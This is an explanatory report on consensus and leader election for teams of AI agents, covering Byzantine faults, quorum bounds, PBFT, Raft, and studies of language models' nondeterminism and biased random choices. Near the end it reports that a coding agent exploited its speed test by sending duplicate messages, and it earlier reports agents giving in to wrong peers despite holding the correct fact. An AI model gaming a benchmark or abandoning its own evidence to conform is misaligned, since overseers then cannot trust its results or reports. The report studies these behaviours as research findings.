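# Leader election and consensus among cooperating AI agents

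## What agreement and leadership mean among AI agents

Consensus and leader election are two basic problems in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on separate machines and exchange messages. A consensus procedure brings a group to one shared decision, and a leader-election procedure makes one member the coordinator of the rest. Both are easy if every member works and every message arrives. Since about 1980, researchers have studied what a group can still achieve when some members stop, malfunction or lie.

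Databases and cloud services rely on algorithms for leader election and consensus. Teams of AI agents now face the same two problems. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that these teams share with networks of ordinary machines: each member sees only its own part of the situation, several members work at once, they coordinate by sending messages, and any of them can fail.

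### Agents, messages and faults

An agent is a program that receives messages, decides what to do, and acts on its own. The agents in this report usually use a language model to produce text, and the software around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or writing to another agent.

Suppose seven agents, numbered 1 to 7, manage a company's database and must decide whether to delete an old backup that is taking up space. Nobody can undo a deletion. Each agent reads the storage logs, runs whatever checks it likes and votes "delete" or "keep". The designers assume that at most two agents are faulty, but don't know which ones. In the usual notation, n = 7 is the number of members and f = 2 is the largest number of faulty members that the procedure must tolerate.

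A member with a crash fault stops responding but never sends anything false. Its crash can still lead working members to different results. Suppose agents 1 to 4 favour deleting a backup and agents 5 to 7 favour keeping it. Agent 4 sends its vote to agents 1 and 2, then crashes. Agent 1 counts four votes to three for deletion, but agent 3, which never received agent 4's vote, counts three against three and has no majority.

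A member with a Byzantine fault can do anything, through error or malice. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around a city, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a plan by messenger. A traitor causes the most trouble by equivocating, which means sending different messages to different members while presenting them as the same. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 honestly vote "delete", agents 4 and 5 honestly vote "keep", and agents 6 and 7 are Byzantine. Agents 6 and 7 tell agent 1 "delete" and agent 4 "keep". Agent 1 counts five to two for deletion and agent 4 counts four to three for keeping, so they reach opposite decisions even though both applied majority rule correctly.

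A simple show of hands does not solve the problem, because a Byzantine member can send different votes to different members. Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to getting the same list of votes to every honest member. If the honest members then apply the same rule to that list, they will agree. Their basic solution needs more than two-thirds of the members to be honest, so a group needs at least seven members to tolerate two Byzantine ones. It also assumes that each message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect when an expected message has not come. A shared chat log in which any agent can post under any name violates the assumption about senders.

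"Honest" is a technical word in this field. An honest member follows the procedure. It may still have misread the logs.

### Consensus and leader election

A procedure solves consensus if it has three properties:

- agreement: no two honest members decide differently;
- validity: the decision respects a rule that ties it to what the members proposed;
- termination: every honest member eventually decides.

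Validity prevents designers from achieving agreement by simply programming all seven agents to answer "keep" regardless of what is in the logs. Researchers use several versions of the rule. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) requires that if all members start with the same value, the group must decide on that value. *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, a set of University of Rochester lecture slides, requires the group to decide on a value that some correct member proposed. When there are only two options, the Rochester rule means that if all five honest agents propose "keep", the group may not decide "delete", but if the honest agents are split, either outcome is allowed.

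A leader election must finish with exactly one member as leader, and all the others must know which one it is and accept it. This requires some difference between the members. Identical deterministic machines arranged in a ring and running the same program in step receive the same messages and stay identical, so if one declares itself leader, they all do. Giving each agent a different number solves this problem, because the group can agree that the highest-numbered working agent leads.

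Agents can wrongly conclude that their leader has stopped working. For example, agent 7 is leading but goes quiet for a minute, so the others elect agent 6. Agent 7 then returns, unaware of the election, and orders the backup deleted while agent 6 is telling everyone to keep it. Electing a leader is itself a kind of consensus, on who leads, and it can fail in the same ways. A bad leader is far less dangerous if it can only propose decisions for the others to vote on than if it can delete the backup by itself.

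### Safety, liveness and time

Computer scientists sort requirements like these into two kinds. Safety means that nothing forbidden ever happens, such as two honest members deciding differently or the group having two leaders at once. Liveness means that something required eventually happens, such as a decision. The two can conflict. A group that never decides anything satisfies safety but not liveness. For the backup, this failure would be tolerable because it only uses up disk space, so the seven agents should stall rather than disagree. A team deciding whether to revoke a stolen password cannot accept an indefinite delay.

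The same division helps classify failures in practice. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language-model agents to settle on a number and recorded separately whether each group reached a valid agreement, stopped without one or ran out of time. Most failures were failures of liveness. The Byzantine agents could not equivocate, so the test left out the hardest attack.

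What a group of agents can guarantee depends on whether there are known limits on message delays and on differences in machine speed. In a synchronous network, both limits are known. If a reply must arrive within ten seconds and agent 3 has sent nothing by then, agent 3 has failed. In an asynchronous network, there are no such limits, so the other agents can't tell whether a silent agent has crashed or is just slow. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision in such a network if even one agent might crash. This holds even if every message arrives and no agent sends false information.

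Dwork and colleagues rejected the option of setting a time limit and treating any member that exceeds it as faulty. If the limit is too short, the group soon counts all its members as faulty, and the guarantees no longer apply to any of them. This is a practical problem for language-model agents, which may answer in two seconds or spend an hour going through logs.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) proposed a middle case between synchronous and asynchronous networks, in two versions. In one, message delay has a limit, but nobody knows what it is. In the other, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment, before which messages may arrive late or not at all. A good procedure for this setting keeps its safety properties however badly the network behaves, and makes progress once the network settles down. Any breach of safety happens at a particular moment,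 and up to that moment a network that will never settle looks the same as one that will settle later. So a procedure that is safe in every network that eventually settles must also be safe in those that never do. When the paper won the Dijkstra Prize, the citation, DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), credited it with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems.

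### Agreement, correctness and authority

When a classical consensus procedure works, every honest agent reaches the same decision, such as "delete". This doesn't establish that the decision was right or that anyone was entitled to make it.

Requiring only agreement was reasonable for the problems researchers had in view. Fischer and colleagues used the example of a database transaction whose results sit on several machines. The machines must all install the results or all discard them. What matters most is that they make the same choice, because otherwise the database contradicts itself. A backup is different because votes can't change whether another copy exists that restores properly.

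Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a small number of traitors from pushing the loyal generals into a bad plan. They found this hard to formalise because it requires defining a bad plan, and they did not attempt it. Instead, they relied on majority voting, arguing that a few traitors can swing a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case "neither decision could be called bad". That argument fails for the backup. Suppose three honest agents vote "keep", while two others misread a log and vote "delete". The two Byzantine agents also vote "delete", this time telling everyone the same thing, and deletion wins by four to three. This satisfies agreement, because all honest agents reach the same decision, and validity, because honest agents proposed it, yet the company has lost its only intact copy. The vote was close because the evidence was easy to misread, not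 because both options were acceptable.

Authority is separate from both agreement and correctness. The seven agents may agree, correctly, that the backup is useless, while company policy reserves the decision to delete it for the person who owns the data. None of the three properties of consensus requires the owner's permission. Conversely, one agent that has the owner's permission may be entitled to delete the backup without a vote. The group needs evidence of who authorised what, which a vote count does not provide.

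### How language-model agents differ from the machines of the theory

Fischer and colleagues defined machines whose current state and incoming message determine what they do next. Messages come from a fixed set, and a machine cannot change its decision once it has recorded it. Language-model agents have none of these features by default, although software around the model can add some of them.

The theorems are about procedures. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, point out that the classical result guarantees that a correct algorithm exists for a large enough honest majority. An agent prompted to help the group agree is improvising rather than running that algorithm, so a group of such agents can fail to agree without contradicting the theorem.

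Randomness is the most obvious difference. A language model produces text by repeatedly drawing the next word or word fragment from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model should always take the likeliest option. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, notes that commercial models vary even then. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, with identical prompts at temperature zero, about 24% of runs of gpt-4o-mini and 9% of runs of llama3.1-8b, both older models, gave distinct outputs. The outputs shared most of their words, so many of the differences may have been only in phrasing. Still, two honest copies of an agent can read the same log and vote differently, and an engineer who reruns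 an agent to check its vote may get a different one. Theorists also use randomness, in procedures that flip coins to break deadlocks, but they know the odds of those coins, while nobody knows the odds that an agent will read a log entry one way or the other.

Agents' messages can also be ambiguous. "The backup looks safe to remove once someone has confirmed the restore test" might be a vote for deletion, a vote against it or no vote yet. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) handles this by pairing each agent's sentence with a structured record that software extracts from it, which includes a verdict, a confidence level and a list of evidence. The agents agree on a value computed from the records, not on the sentences. This makes the counting exact, but the extraction can introduce errors, such as recording a hesitant sentence as a firm "delete".

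Agents also change their answers after reading what others wrote. So do classical machines before they commit, but by a fixed rule. In one well-studied family of procedures, each member repeatedly moves its opinion towards the average of its neighbours' opinions. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, checked whether language models behave like this. Let an agent give a claim probability x, let a peer give it y, and let x′ be the agent's revised figure. The peer's influence is then

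λ = (x′ − x) / (y − x).

If the agent starts at 0.60, the peer is at 0.80 and the agent moves to 0.70, λ is 0.5 because the agent has moved halfway to its peer, which is ordinary averaging. If the agent instead moves to 0.55, away from its peer, λ is −0.25. Averaging requires λ to lie between 0 and 1 and not to depend on how the peer words its message. Across eight fairly small models and 73,080 exchanges, Dhayalkar found values outside that range, some of them negative, and that wording changed the result.

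A changed answer is also hard to interpret. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared agents that reconsidered alone, agents that saw their peers' positions and agents that also saw the reasoning. Some answers changed even with no peers present, and when a peer had the correct answer, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, and the researchers read the agent's internal activations as it replied. In all four models, they found cases where an agent had given in while still representing the intermediate fact behind its original answer. A small change in set-up, hiding the agent's earlier answer, raised the share of questions on which one small model gave in from 8% to 89%. If agent 4 switches to "delete" after reading six messages in favour, the switch may be weak evidence of what agent 4 would conclude from the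 logs.

Finally, f is the number of faulty members, so a designer who sets it to two assumes that no more than two agents will be faulty. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial overlap in errors even between different models. Seven copies that all misread the same log entry would follow the procedure correctly and vote unanimously to delete the backup.

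## How many faulty members a group can survive

A group needs 2f + 1 members to survive f crash faults and 3f + 1 to survive f Byzantine faults, so seven agents can tolerate three that crash or two that lie. Both formulas come from counting how many members two quorums must share, where a quorum is a set of members large enough for their matching votes to make a decision final. The formulas assume partial synchrony, where nobody can be sure how long a message will take. If delays have a known limit, some of these requirements are lower.

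### Crash faults

Suppose five agents must survive two crashes. An agent that waits for votes from four members might wait forever, so the quorum can't exceed three. Any two groups of three drawn from five agents share at least one member, because 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. Three votes for "delete" and three for "keep" would therefore require at least one agent to vote both ways, which an agent that can only crash never does. In general, if f of n = 2f + 1 agents may crash and the quorum is f + 1, any two quorums share at least 2(f + 1) − (2f + 1) = 1 member.

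The overlap also protects decisions the group has already made. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explains the figure this way. Up to f members may be slow to answer rather than crashed, and up to f of those that did answer may crash afterwards. If f + 1 members recorded the decision, at least one of them will still be running.

Four agents can't survive two crashes if message delays have no known limit. Dwork and colleagues proved this by splitting the group in half. Suppose agents 1 and 2 propose "keep", agents 3 and 4 propose "delete", and messages between the pairs are very slow. Agents 1 and 2 hear nothing from the other pair, which may have crashed, so eventually they have to decide alone. Agents 3 and 4 may also have proposed "keep", in which case validity allows only "keep", so agents 1 and 2 decide "keep". By the same reasoning, agents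 3 and 4 decide "delete", and the messages that would have revealed the conflict arrive too late. With a known limit on delays, silence beyond the limit proves a crash, and the group can survive any number of crashes.

### Byzantine faults

A Byzantine agent can vote both ways, so an overlap of one is no protection if the shared agent is the liar. The overlap has to contain more than f members. Writing q for the quorum, there are two requirements:

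- q ≤ n − f, because f members may stay silent;
- 2q − n ≥ f + 1, because two quorums must share at least one honest member.

Substituting the largest allowed quorum, q = n − f, into the overlap requirement gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. With exactly 3f + 1 members the quorum is 2f + 1, and two quorums share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 members.

With seven agents, of which at most f = 2 are Byzantine, a quorum is five, so any two quorums share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 agents. At least one of the shared agents is honest and votes only once, so "delete" and "keep" can't both reach five votes.

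With six agents, the quorum can be no more than four, so two quorums may share only two agents. Suppose agents 5 and 6 are Byzantine. They tell agents 1 and 2 "delete" and agents 3 and 4 "keep". If agents 1 and 2 also vote to delete, and agents 3 and 4 vote to keep, the first pair counts four votes for deletion while the second counts four for keeping.

An eighth agent would not let the group tolerate a third liar, which takes ten members, but it would raise the quorum to six. Castro and Liskov noted in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999) that members beyond 3f + 1 slow the group down without making it more resilient.

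### Three members and one liar

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, the paper that introduced the problem, that a system of three processors can't tolerate one faulty processor if it may send inconsistent messages. According to Lamport's note on the paper, people had generally assumed that three were enough. That might seem right because two honest agents can outvote one liar.

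The procedure must leave every honest member with the same list of votes, and that list must show each honest member's vote correctly. Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C. A hears "delete" from C, then hears from B that C said "keep". If B is the liar, C is honest and A must record "delete" for C.

Agent B can also face the reverse case, where C tells it "keep" and A then tells it that C said "delete". If A is the liar, C is honest and B must record "keep".

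If C is the liar instead, it can tell A "delete" and B "keep", while A and B truthfully report what they heard. A receives exactly the messages it would if B were lying, so it records "delete". B receives exactly the messages it would if A were lying, so it records "keep", and the two honest agents end up with different lists.

Further discussion doesn't help, because the liar can keep each conversation consistent with a different story. The formal proof holds even with unlimited rounds of messages. The argument also extends to any group with n ≤ 3f, because such a group can be divided into three camps of at most f members. For example, six agents form three pairs, and a lying pair can do to the other two pairs what C did to A and B. Lamport and colleagues showed that even approximate agreement, such as getting generals to attack within ten minutes of one another, needs the same two-thirds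 honest majority as exact agreement.

A fourth agent, D, breaks the deadlock. Each agent sends its vote to the others and then relays what it heard, so A, B and D each have three reports of C's vote and take the majority. If C tells A and B "delete" but tells D "keep", all three honest agents get two reports of "delete" and one of "keep", so they all record "delete". If C is honest and B misreports C's vote, A and D still have two correct reports each. Surviving f liars this way takes f + 1 rounds, with agents passing on reports of reports.

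### What signatures change

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether someone altered it. A liar can still sign two conflicting votes, but it can't forge an honest member's vote. In the three-agent case, B can no longer falsely claim that C said "keep", because it would need C's signature. If C did sign two conflicting votes, A and B exchange them, see that C is faulty, and record the same default for it.

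The remaining danger is that C shows one of its votes to a single agent at the last moment. Lamport and colleagues solved this by having every recipient sign a vote before passing it on, for f + 1 rounds. A vote that first appears in the final round carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is honest and has already sent it to everyone. If delays have a known limit, the honest members end up with identical lists no matter how many members lie.

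Lamport's note gives a more cautious figure for signed messages, 2f + 1, probably because honest agents can hold identical lists of votes and still reach a bad decision. If four of seven agents lie, the honest three can agree on what everyone voted, but the four liars can still decide the outcome of a majority count.

The procedure also depends on agents knowing when to stop waiting for messages. Under partial synchrony they don't know, and Dwork and colleagues proved that the 3f + 1 bound then holds even with signatures. In the six-agent example above, suppose agents 5 and 6 send signed "delete" messages to one honest pair and signed "keep" messages to the other, while the network delays all messages between the pairs. Agents 1 and 2 can't wait to hear from agents 3 and 4, because those might be the two faulty members. The conflicting signatures eventually expose agents 5 and 6, but by then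 the honest pairs have made different decisions and the backup may already have been deleted.

The smallest groups that can survive f faults, as Dwork and colleagues set them out, are:

| Type of fault | Known limit on delays | Partial synchrony |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | any size | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine, signed messages | any size | 3f + 1 |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

### The Fischer, Lynch and Paterson result

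The table leaves out asynchronous networks, where the 1985 theorem of Fischer and colleagues rules out a guaranteed decision by any deterministic procedure. Their proof describes a run in which the seven agents stay undecided forever. Call a situation open if the group could still end up with either decision, depending on which messages arrive first. (The paper's word is bivalent.)

The proof first shows that at least one starting point is open, meaning that the initial votes don't fix the result. Suppose instead that they always did. If we start from votes that lead to "keep" and change them one agent at a time until they lead to "delete", at some point changing one agent's vote, say agent 4's, flips the result. If agent 4 crashes before it sends anything, the other six can't distinguish the starting points before and after that change, so they must reach the same decision from both. One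 of these starting points could therefore lead to either decision, which contradicts the assumption.

Next, the proof shows that the network can keep the situation open. Take any message waiting for agent 4. The claim is that the network can deliver it, perhaps after a delay, without closing off either decision. If that were false, there would be two situations one step apart such that delivering the message in the earlier one forces "keep" and delivering it in the later one forces "delete", or the reverse. There are two cases:

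- If another agent took the step between them, the order makes no difference. Delivering the message and then taking the step leads to the same place as taking the step and then delivering the message. That place can't force both "keep" and "delete".
- If agent 4 took the step, suppose it goes silent just before. The other six must decide without it, since it may have crashed. But it may only be slow, and when it resumes, its next moves could still force either result. The six have decided while the decision was still open, which is impossible.

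The network can now cycle through the agents, delivering the oldest message waiting for each one at a time that keeps more than one decision possible. Every message arrives and no agent crashes, but the group never decides, because the agents have to allow for a crash that they can't distinguish from a delay.

The timing of faults affects whether a group can reach a decision. Fischer and colleagues also gave a procedure that always reaches one if a majority of members are working at the start and none of the working members crashes later, even though nobody knows in advance which members are dead.

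Randomness offers one way round the theorem. In Michael Ben-Or's 1983 procedure, members that see no clear result flip coins for their next vote. An adversary controlling the network can time delays to keep a deterministic procedure undecided, but can't see the coin flips in advance. Endless indecision remains possible, but its probability is zero. In a simplified example where five agents all have to flip, their coins match with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 in each round, so the chance that they still haven't matched after 100 rounds is about 0.16%.

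Under partial synchrony, by contrast, agents use timers only to decide when to try again, so a timer that expires too soon wastes effort but does not let agents reach different decisions.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

The best-known procedure of this kind is Castro and Liskov's Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT). It keeps identical copies of a service on 3f + 1 machines by making them carry out the same requests in the same order. One member, the primary, proposes the order and the others check it. The group is always in a numbered "view", which determines the primary.

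Suppose the seven agents each keep a register of which backups the company may delete. An engineer sends a signed request D, "approve deletion of the backup". An auditor sends a signed request K, "put a hold on the backup". If K comes first, the agents will refuse D. Agent 1, the primary, is Byzantine. The next free place in the order of requests is number 12, and agent 1 proposes it for both D and K.

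In the pre-prepare phase, agent 1 sends a signed message saying "number 12 is D" to agents 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another saying "number 12 is K" to agents 6 and 7. Each agent checks the signatures and the view, and that it hasn't already accepted something else for number 12 in that view. Both messages pass because each agent has seen only one of them.

In the **prepare** phase, each agent other than the primary tells everyone which request it accepted. To move to the next phase, an agent needs the primary's proposal and 2f = 4 matching prepare messages, including its own, so five members must back the same request. Agents 2 to 5 have four messages for D. Agents 6 and 7 have only two for K, so they stop. The two requests can't both get through this phase, because two sets of five would share at least three members, and at least one of those three would have to be an honest agent that had backed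 both requests.

**Commit.** Agents 2 to 5 announce that they are ready to commit D. An agent acts on a request only after it receives 2f + 1 = 5 matching commit messages. Agent 1 misbehaves again by sending its commit message only to agent 2. Agent 2 now has five and carries out D, while agents 3, 4 and 5 have only four and cannot carry it out.

In the reply phase, the storage system, acting for the engineer, waits for f + 1 = 3 matching replies from different agents, so that at least one comes from an honest agent. So far it has a reply from agent 2 and perhaps one from agent 1, so it doesn't delete anything yet.

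The other agents' timers then run out, and the group replaces agent 1 as primary. The new primary must collect signed reports from five agents, and any five include at least two of agents 2 to 5, because 4 + 5 − 7 = 2. The reports from those agents contain the prepare messages for D, so D has to stay at number 12. The remaining honest agents carry out D, K takes a later number, and agent 2 doesn't have to reverse anything.

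This recovery is why agents vote in two rounds. If agents acted straight after the prepare phase, agent 2 might act when no other agent had received all four messages. The new primary could then collect five reports without hearing from agent 2 and give number 12 to K.

In this example, the lying agent, Agent 1, still influenced which of two genuine requests came first, and the company lost the backup. Agent 1 couldn't forge a request or make the honest agents disagree.

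PBFT relies on timing for liveness but not for safety. To make progress, it needs message delays not to keep growing faster than its timers. Castro and Liskov tested it on a replicated file server, which ran only 3% slower than the standard unreplicated version. This mattered because most earlier protocols for Byzantine faults were either too slow for practical use or relied on known delay limits. An attacker can break protocols that rely on such limits by slowing down honest machines until the group expels them.

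### What the theorems assume

All these results assume that the members are known from the start. In PBFT, every member holds the others' public keys and uses them to check signatures. If outsiders can join under invented names, one attacker can add more than f faulty members.

The designer must also choose f correctly. With three liars among seven agents, the three members that two quorums share might all be lying, and the group can reach two conflicting decisions without warning. Castro and Liskov assumed that members fail independently, and recommended giving each one different software, a different operating system, a different administrator and a different root password. Seven copies of one model running on one company's account are far from independent.

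PBFT also requires that the same request, applied to the same register, always has the same result. A request such as "Read the logs and decide whether the backup is safe to delete" fails this requirement if a language model handles it, since two honest agents may answer differently. PBFT can handle values that differ between machines, such as clock readings. The primary gathers signed values from 2f + 1 members, the group agrees on that set, and every member applies the same calculation to it. Designers could treat the agents' verdicts the same way, with ordinary code running the protocol and the language models supplying only the inputs.

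The thresholds help only a group that runs a correct procedure. When Anand and Pappas prompted small language-model agents to agree on a number, the agents often failed with far fewer liars than the 3f + 1 bound allows. A fixed rule for discarding extreme proposals restored agreement. It worked even with more liars than the bound allows, because the bound covers the worst possible attack and these liars used a crude one.

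### A consensus protocol designed by an AI agent

Lamport and colleagues warned readers to distrust informal arguments about these algorithms, including their own explanation of the three-general case, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. In October 2026, an AI agent found more such proofs in published protocols.

*The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-GREEMENT, a system built around OpenAI's Codex coding agent. The system gives the agent notes on 22 consensus papers, a code framework for building and timing new protocols, and a library for proving them safe in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The agent produced a protocol called A-GREEMENT, which the researchers believe is the first consensus protocol both designed and implemented by a language-model agent. The search and the proof took about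 24 hours and cost an estimated $199. Ten of the 20 search rounds produced a working prototype, and the agent rejected the ideas from the other ten before building them.

A-GREEMENT handles crash faults only, with n = 2f + 1, and keeps copies of a database in distant locations. It is designed mainly to let users read from one nearby machine. The overlap argument normally fails for such reads, because the nearby machine may not belong to the majority that accepted the latest change. A-GREEMENT therefore completes a change only after both a majority and every machine authorised to answer reads of that item have accepted it. With five or nine machines, its average response time was 33.3% lower than that of the fastest existing protocol when 5% of requests were changes, and 12.2% lower when half were, although in the second case its slowest 1% of responses took longer than the best competing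 protocol's.

Most of the protocol's mechanisms come from earlier protocols. The specialised tools seem to have mattered. In an uncontrolled comparison, the researchers gave Codex an existing codebase without their notes or proof library. After 20 rounds it had made only marginal improvements, and several of its versions stopped working even though a majority of machines had survived.

While the researchers were building the proof library, AI-GREEMENT found four safety flaws that, as far as they know, nobody had reported. Two are in EPaxos Revisited, a protocol in which machines order commands using lists of which commands depend on which. To save time, a machine can drop a dependency that appears to come later. The agent found that the information used for this decision may still change afterward, and that dropping one command can hide others behind it that still matter. Either flaw can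 lead two machines to carry out conflicting commands in opposite orders.

The other two flaws are in Bodega, a protocol with fast local reads. In the first, a user reads a new value from a nearby machine, but a later read from the leader returns the old one. The second is in how Bodega's software retries requests. Suppose one user sets x to 1 but the confirmation is late. A second user reads 1 and changes x to 2. The first user's software then retries under a new request number, so the machines carry out the same request twice and x goes back to 1, even though they agree on the order of the requests.

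A-GREEMENT inherited one of Bodega's flaws, and the researchers had to remove it. They also caught the agent exploiting the speed test. The test gave each message its own random delay, so the agent sent duplicates over two connections to the same machine and used whichever arrived first. This is unlikely to help on a real network.

The computer-checked proof covers safety but not liveness. It applies to a mathematical model of the protocol, so a person still has to check that the model matches the software. Burgelin and colleagues concluded that consensus research still needs human experts to choose the requirements and to check what the agents produce.

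## How a group chooses a leader and replaces a bad one

A group with many decisions to make usually relies on a leader. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) argues that electing a leader first and letting it coordinate the decisions is simpler and faster than having all members act as equals. The group then has to pick one member, and replace it if it fails, without ending up with two leaders.

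### Why identical agents can't elect a leader

If identical machines in a ring run the same deterministic program in step, they stay identical, so none can become the only leader. Dana Angluin proved this in 1980. In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh restate her argument for a ring of four processors, where opposite processors are always in the same state. If one concludes that it is the leader, the opposite one does too, so the election either produces two leaders or never ends.

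Knowing that there are four of them doesn't help the members. Uneven delays don't help either, because the procedure has to work under every pattern of delays, including one that keeps the members in step.

The two solutions are to give the members distinct names, so that the highest can lead, and to let them make random choices. In Itai and Rodeh's procedure, when *k* members remain, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*k*. Each candidate sends a token around the ring so that every member can count the candidates. A sole candidate becomes leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next phase, and if there are none, the same members try again. With five members, the chance of exactly one candidate in the first phase is 5 × 1/5 × (4/5)⁴, or 41%, and the election takes about 2.3 phases on average. The average approaches 2.44 as the ring grows.

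### Asking language models for random numbers

Copies of one model with the same prompt come close to Angluin's identical members. Their output varies, but this helps only if it leads them to choose differently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tend to do well in games where they must choose the same action and badly where they must choose different ones, even if they know they are copies. *Theory of Scene* (2026) found that trying to predict the other agent doesn't break the tie, because an agent that models its own copy reproduces its own indecision. Mixing models helps only partly. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of different models still gave matching answers at a rate well above the 14% for humans.

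An obvious remedy is for each agent to draw a random number, and the agent with the highest number leads. If five agents draw uniformly from 1 to 100, there is a tie for the highest number in about 2.5% of elections, and the tied agents can draw again.

Language models do far worse than this. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls, and it answered 42 in 78% of them. If five copies answered independently at that rate, at least two would choose 42 in 99% of elections, and all five would in 29%. When told not to pick 42, the model picked 37 in 52% of calls. Models from five other families also picked one number disproportionately often: 73, 47, 53, 42 or 1, depending on the family. GPT-4o could describe various distributions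 accurately but couldn't draw from them. Training a raw text predictor to be an assistant made the problem worse in all three model families where the researchers could compare the model before and after.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the models failed on all 15. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) asked three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. An attacker who knew which server a model inspected least would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time by attacking it, compared with 75% if the inspections were truly random. The same bias in an election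 would let an outsider guess the winner.

Some evidence supports the other side. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models chose four-digit PINs almost uniformly. But when choosing whole numbers from −10 to 10, Kimi K2.5 was nearly uniform when prompted in English and not at all random when prompted in Chinese. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for random 16-character strings and found that every model favoured some characters. Strings like these might still differ enough to prevent ties, but they wouldn't give every agent an equal chance of winning.

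The safer solution is for ordinary software to draw the number and give it to the agent. Gu and colleagues found that even fairly small models could turn a supplied random number into a uniform choice. Having the model write its own code to draw the number is less reliable. In their tests, the code often produced the same output on every run, probably because the environment restarted the random number generator from the same starting value, or seed. Using the current time as the seed mostly solved this, but runs that happened almost simultaneously could still favour certain numbers. Agents that all start an election when their leader disappears would run their code almost simultaneously, so they could have the same problem.

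### Highest-number election on a ring

Distinct names avoid the need for randomness. Ernest Chang and Rosemary Roberts published a simple procedure for a ring in 1979. Suppose five agents sit clockwise in the order 2, 4, 1, 5, 3, and each can send messages only to the next. Agent 2 notices that there is no leader and sends the number 2 to agent 4. Each agent that receives a number compares it with its own:

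- if the number it receives is higher, it passes that number on;
- if the number is lower, it sends its own instead, unless it has already sent or passed on a number in this election, in which case it sends nothing;
- if the number is its own, it has won.

Agent 4 replaces the 2 with a 4, agent 1 passes the 4 on, and agent 5 replaces it with a 5. The 5 then travels through agents 3, 2, 4 and 1 and back to agent 5. Its return shows that no agent has a higher number, so agent 5 sends a final message around the ring to announce that it is the leader. The election takes eight messages and the announcement takes five. If several agents start elections at once, the second rule removes the extra messages.

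The procedure has no defence against false numbers, so an agent can win by claiming a higher number than all the others. An honest agent with the highest number wins every time, however badly it leads. A crashed agent also breaks the ring, and the others have to reconnect it before they can hold an election.

### Raft

When Ongaro and Ousterhout designed Raft, a consensus algorithm for groups of servers, they first planned to rank candidates. A lower-ranked server had to step aside for a higher-ranked one but take over if that server failed, and trying too early could disrupt the election. Each time they fixed one problem, another appeared, so they replaced the ranks with random waiting times.

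Raft divides time into numbered terms, with at most one leader in each. The leader regularly sends short messages called heartbeats. A member that receives no heartbeat within its election timeout moves to the next term, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each member has one vote per term and gives it to the first eligible candidate that asks. To win, a candidate needs votes from a majority of the whole group, and crashed members still count toward the group's size. Since any two majorities overlap, two candidates can't both win the same term.

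Suppose agent 5 leads a group of five agents in term 7 and then freezes. Agents 1 and 2 time out at almost the same time, and both start term 8 by voting for themselves. Agent 3 receives agent 1's request first and votes for agent 1, while agent 4 receives agent 2's request first and votes for agent 2. Each candidate has two votes and needs three, so term 8 ends without a leader.

The agents wait again, each for a new random time between 150 and 300 milliseconds. Agent 1 draws 170 milliseconds and the others draw longer times, so agent 1 starts term 9 while they are still waiting, and agents 2, 3 and 4 vote for it. Its heartbeats then stop them from starting their own elections.

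Agent 5 now resumes, still acting as leader, and orders the others to delete the backup. They reject the order because it is marked term 7 and they have reached term 9. Their replies carry the newer number, so agent 5 steps down. If agent 3 had been cut off along with agent 5 and still followed it, the two would have been one short of the majority needed to make the order final.

Raft can block only orders that go through the group. If agent 5 has its own password for the storage system, it can resume running and delete the backup without the group's approval. To prevent this, the storage system itself would have to keep track of terms and reject orders from earlier terms.

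A new leader must also know what the group has already decided, so members refuse to vote for a candidate whose record is less up to date than their own. Every final decision is in the records of a majority, and a candidate needs votes from a majority. These majorities overlap, so a candidate that missed a decision would need the vote of at least one member that has it on record, and that member would refuse.

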